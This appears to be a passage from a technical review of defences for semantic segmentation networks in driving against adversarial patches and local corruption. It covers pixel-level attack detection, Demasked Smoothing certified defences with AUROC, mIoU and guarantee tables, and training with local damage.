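A pixel's score at each layer is minus the squared distance from its features to the nearest class, measured relative to the usual variation. A very low score means that the features aren't typical of any class. A small classifier combines the scores from all the layers to estimate whether the model was fooled at that pixel. A second classifier, trained on the totals of each image's pixel scores, checks whole images.

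They report the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. For pixels, this is the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen fooled pixel as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unaffected one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. These are the results for individual pixels in Cityscapes images, for three attacks that perturb only part of the image:

| Network | Universal patch | All static pixels | Selected static rectangles |
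|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| PSPNet | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| PSANet | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| DANet | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

For whole images under the same attacks, the detector's AUROC was between 0.87 and 1.00. An older method, which compares predictions on 50 overlapping crops, scored 0.50 to 0.71. Another, which generates a new image from the predicted labels and compares it with the original, scored 0.63 to 1.00 but was below 0.85 in all but one case. Both older methods were designed for attacks that change the whole segmentation, and removing a few cars leaves most of it unchanged.

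Nakka and Salzmann acknowledge that the detector needs to get better at locating the fooled pixels. A detector with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms. For example, if an attack fools 10% of the pixels, a detector that flags 80% of those and 15% of the others will flag 21.5% of the image, and almost two thirds of the flagged pixels will be false alarms.

In the main experiments, the attacker did not try to evade the detector, so the reported scores apply to attackers who are unaware of it. An attacker who knew about the detector could add the feature distance to the quantity that the attack minimises, to look for a perturbation that changes the labels while keeping the features close to normal. The tests also did not include natural corruption, such as noise and snow. These change a network's features too, so the detector might flag them, which could be useful in a car.

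### Hiding the patch without knowing where it is

A system could cover up an adversarial patch if it had the patch's location, but a detector of fooled pixels doesn't provide that. Masking methods don't need the location because they try many positions. Minority Reports, a 2020 defence for image classifiers, slides a mask across the image so that at least one position hides the patch completely, and disagreement between the resulting predictions can reveal an attack. Masking is harder to use for segmentation because the network also has to label the pixels under the mask.

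*Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) introduces Demasked Smoothing, which fills in masked areas of an image before segmenting it. The method works with any segmentation network and needs no retraining. Both of its versions provide guarantees against every patch up to a chosen size, including patches made by an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works.

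The recovery version tries to keep the labels correct despite the patch. In its most successful form, it works as follows:

1. Divide the image into columns as wide as the largest patch.
2. Make five masked copies of the image. The first shows columns 1, 6, 11 and so on, the second shows columns 2, 7, 12 and so on, and each column is visible in only one copy.
3. Fill in the hidden parts of each copy with an inpainting network, which reconstructs missing areas from what is visible.
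4. Segment all five copies and give each pixel the label with the most votes.

A patch can touch at most two neighbouring columns, so it can affect at most two of the five copies. If all five agree on a pixel's label in the clean image, at least three will still vote for it after an attack, and the label can't change. The guarantee covers only pixels with unanimous votes, and their labels can still be wrong, because all five copies can make the same mistake.

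The detection version raises an alert instead of correcting the label. It uses overlapping masks, so that at least one mask fully covers any patch. For an image 2,048 pixels wide and a patch 145 pixels wide, 13 masks would be enough if each were 300 pixels wide and started 156 pixels after the previous one. The method fills in and segments each masked copy, and it raises an alert at any pixel where the copies disagree with the normal prediction. If a pixel has no alert in the clean image, a patch can't change its label without causing one.

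The researchers tested both versions on ADE20K. The table shows the average share of an image's pixels with a label that was both correct and guaranteed, along with mIoU, all in per cent:

| Network | Normal mIoU | Detection, patch of 1% | Recovery, patch of 0.5% | mIoU with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT-B | 53.1 | 63.6 | 46.2 | 24.9 |
| Swin-B | 48.1 | 61.4 | 46.1 | 22.4 |
| PSPNet | 44.4 | 60.6 | 44.9 | 19.2 |

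Recovery more than halves mIoU even without an attack, because the segmentation network has to label images in which the inpainting network has generated four fifths of the picture. Detection does not change the normal output, but it falsely flags about 20% of the correctly labelled pixels in clean images.

These results depend on reconstruction. When Yatsura and colleagues adapted an earlier classifier defence to segment the masked images directly, its mIoU was 0.4%. Adding reconstruction raised this to 9.1%, and Demasked Smoothing with its own masks reached 19.1% on the same images.

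The protection also varies by class. With BEiT-B and recovery, the guaranteed share averaged 41% across large classes such as road, building and sky, but only 13% across all classes. A patch can completely cover a small object, and no defence can then recover the object from the image. In driving scenes, distant pedestrians therefore have the least protection.

The guarantees cover patches that are small compared with those used in driving attacks. A square patch covering 0.5% of a full-size Cityscapes image is about 102 pixels wide, and one covering 1% is about 145 pixels wide. The smallest patches that Nesti and colleagues pasted into street images covered 2.1%. On 200 ADE20K images, detection still worked well for patches of up to 5%, while recovery got steadily worse as the patch grew to 2%. The guarantees also assume a single patch, so they wouldn't cover the attacks with two billboards.

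The guarantee holds for any pattern inside the patch, so natural damage such as a splash of mud can't change a guaranteed label if it fits within the chosen patch size. Noise over half the image is far above that limit, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

Both recovery and detection are much too slow for driving. On five graphics processors, recovery took about 1.2 hours for 2,000 images and detection took 2 hours, or roughly 11 and 18 seconds of processor time per image. The tests also used everyday scenes, so the guaranteed shares could be different for street images.

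### Training with local damage

Training on partly damaged images can improve robustness without adding computation once the network is in use. For example, training on soiled images has already helped against generated dirt. Simpler methods use damage that isn't meant to look real. Cutout blanks out a random square of the image, CutMix fills the square with a piece of another image, and a third method fills random squares with noise.

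Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues point out that segmentation researchers rarely use Cutout or CutMix. The closest experiment on street images is by Hamscher and colleagues, who trained models on partly repainted images.

Cutout and CutMix could improve accuracy in different parts of a corrupted image. If researchers keep the original labels under Cutout's blank square, the network has to predict them from the surroundings, which should improve accuracy inside damaged areas. In CutMix for segmentation, the pasted piece comes from a different scene and keeps its own labels. The network has to label that piece correctly without letting it change the labels around it, which should improve accuracy outside damaged areas. It is still an open question whether either benefit appears in practice.

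*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving system that learns which parts of its input are reliable by training on local damage. The system combines a camera with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The researchers simulate eight camera faults, including patches of noise, local flare and mud on the lens, and five lidar faults. Each fault comes with a map that rates the damage at every pixel from 0 (untouched) to 1 (destroyed).

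The camera network learns to produce a segmentation and a depth map, along with an estimate V of how uncertain each value is. Training with the damage maps makes it assign higher uncertainty to more heavily damaged pixels. When the system combines the two sensors, it multiplies the information from each area by exp(−ηV), where η is a learned number. If ηV is 0, all the information gets through, and if ηV is 3, only about 5% does. The system can therefore ignore a muddy corner of the camera image and still use the rest.

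When the camera, the lidar or both were damaged in the CARLA simulator, this system drove better than the systems Tao and colleagues compared it with. They measured driving performance, not segmentation accuracy inside and outside the damaged area, so it isn't clear how much the segmentation improved. The method also needs a second sensor to make up for what the camera loses.

Tao and colleagues tested sensor faults, not attacks. An attacker who knew about the uncertainty estimate could look for a patch that changes the prediction while keeping the estimated uncertainty low. More generally, a network trained to ignore random noise or mud has not been trained on patterns computed to cause wrong predictions.

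Researchers could include adversarial patterns in training by attacking a random square in each image. This might lower accuracy on clean images, since PSPNet lost a lot of clean mIoU when Halmosi and colleagues trained it only on images attacked in full. The loss might be smaller with a small square because most of each image stays clean, but every training step would still need several extra gradient calculations.

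A fair test would train the same SegFormer and the same convolutional network in four ways: normally, with noise over the whole image, with noise in random squares, and with attacks in random squares. The 14-model benchmark could then measure accuracy inside and outside the corrupted area. The test attacks should be stronger than the training attacks and use squares of different sizes, so that a network can't do well just by learning to resist one particular attack.
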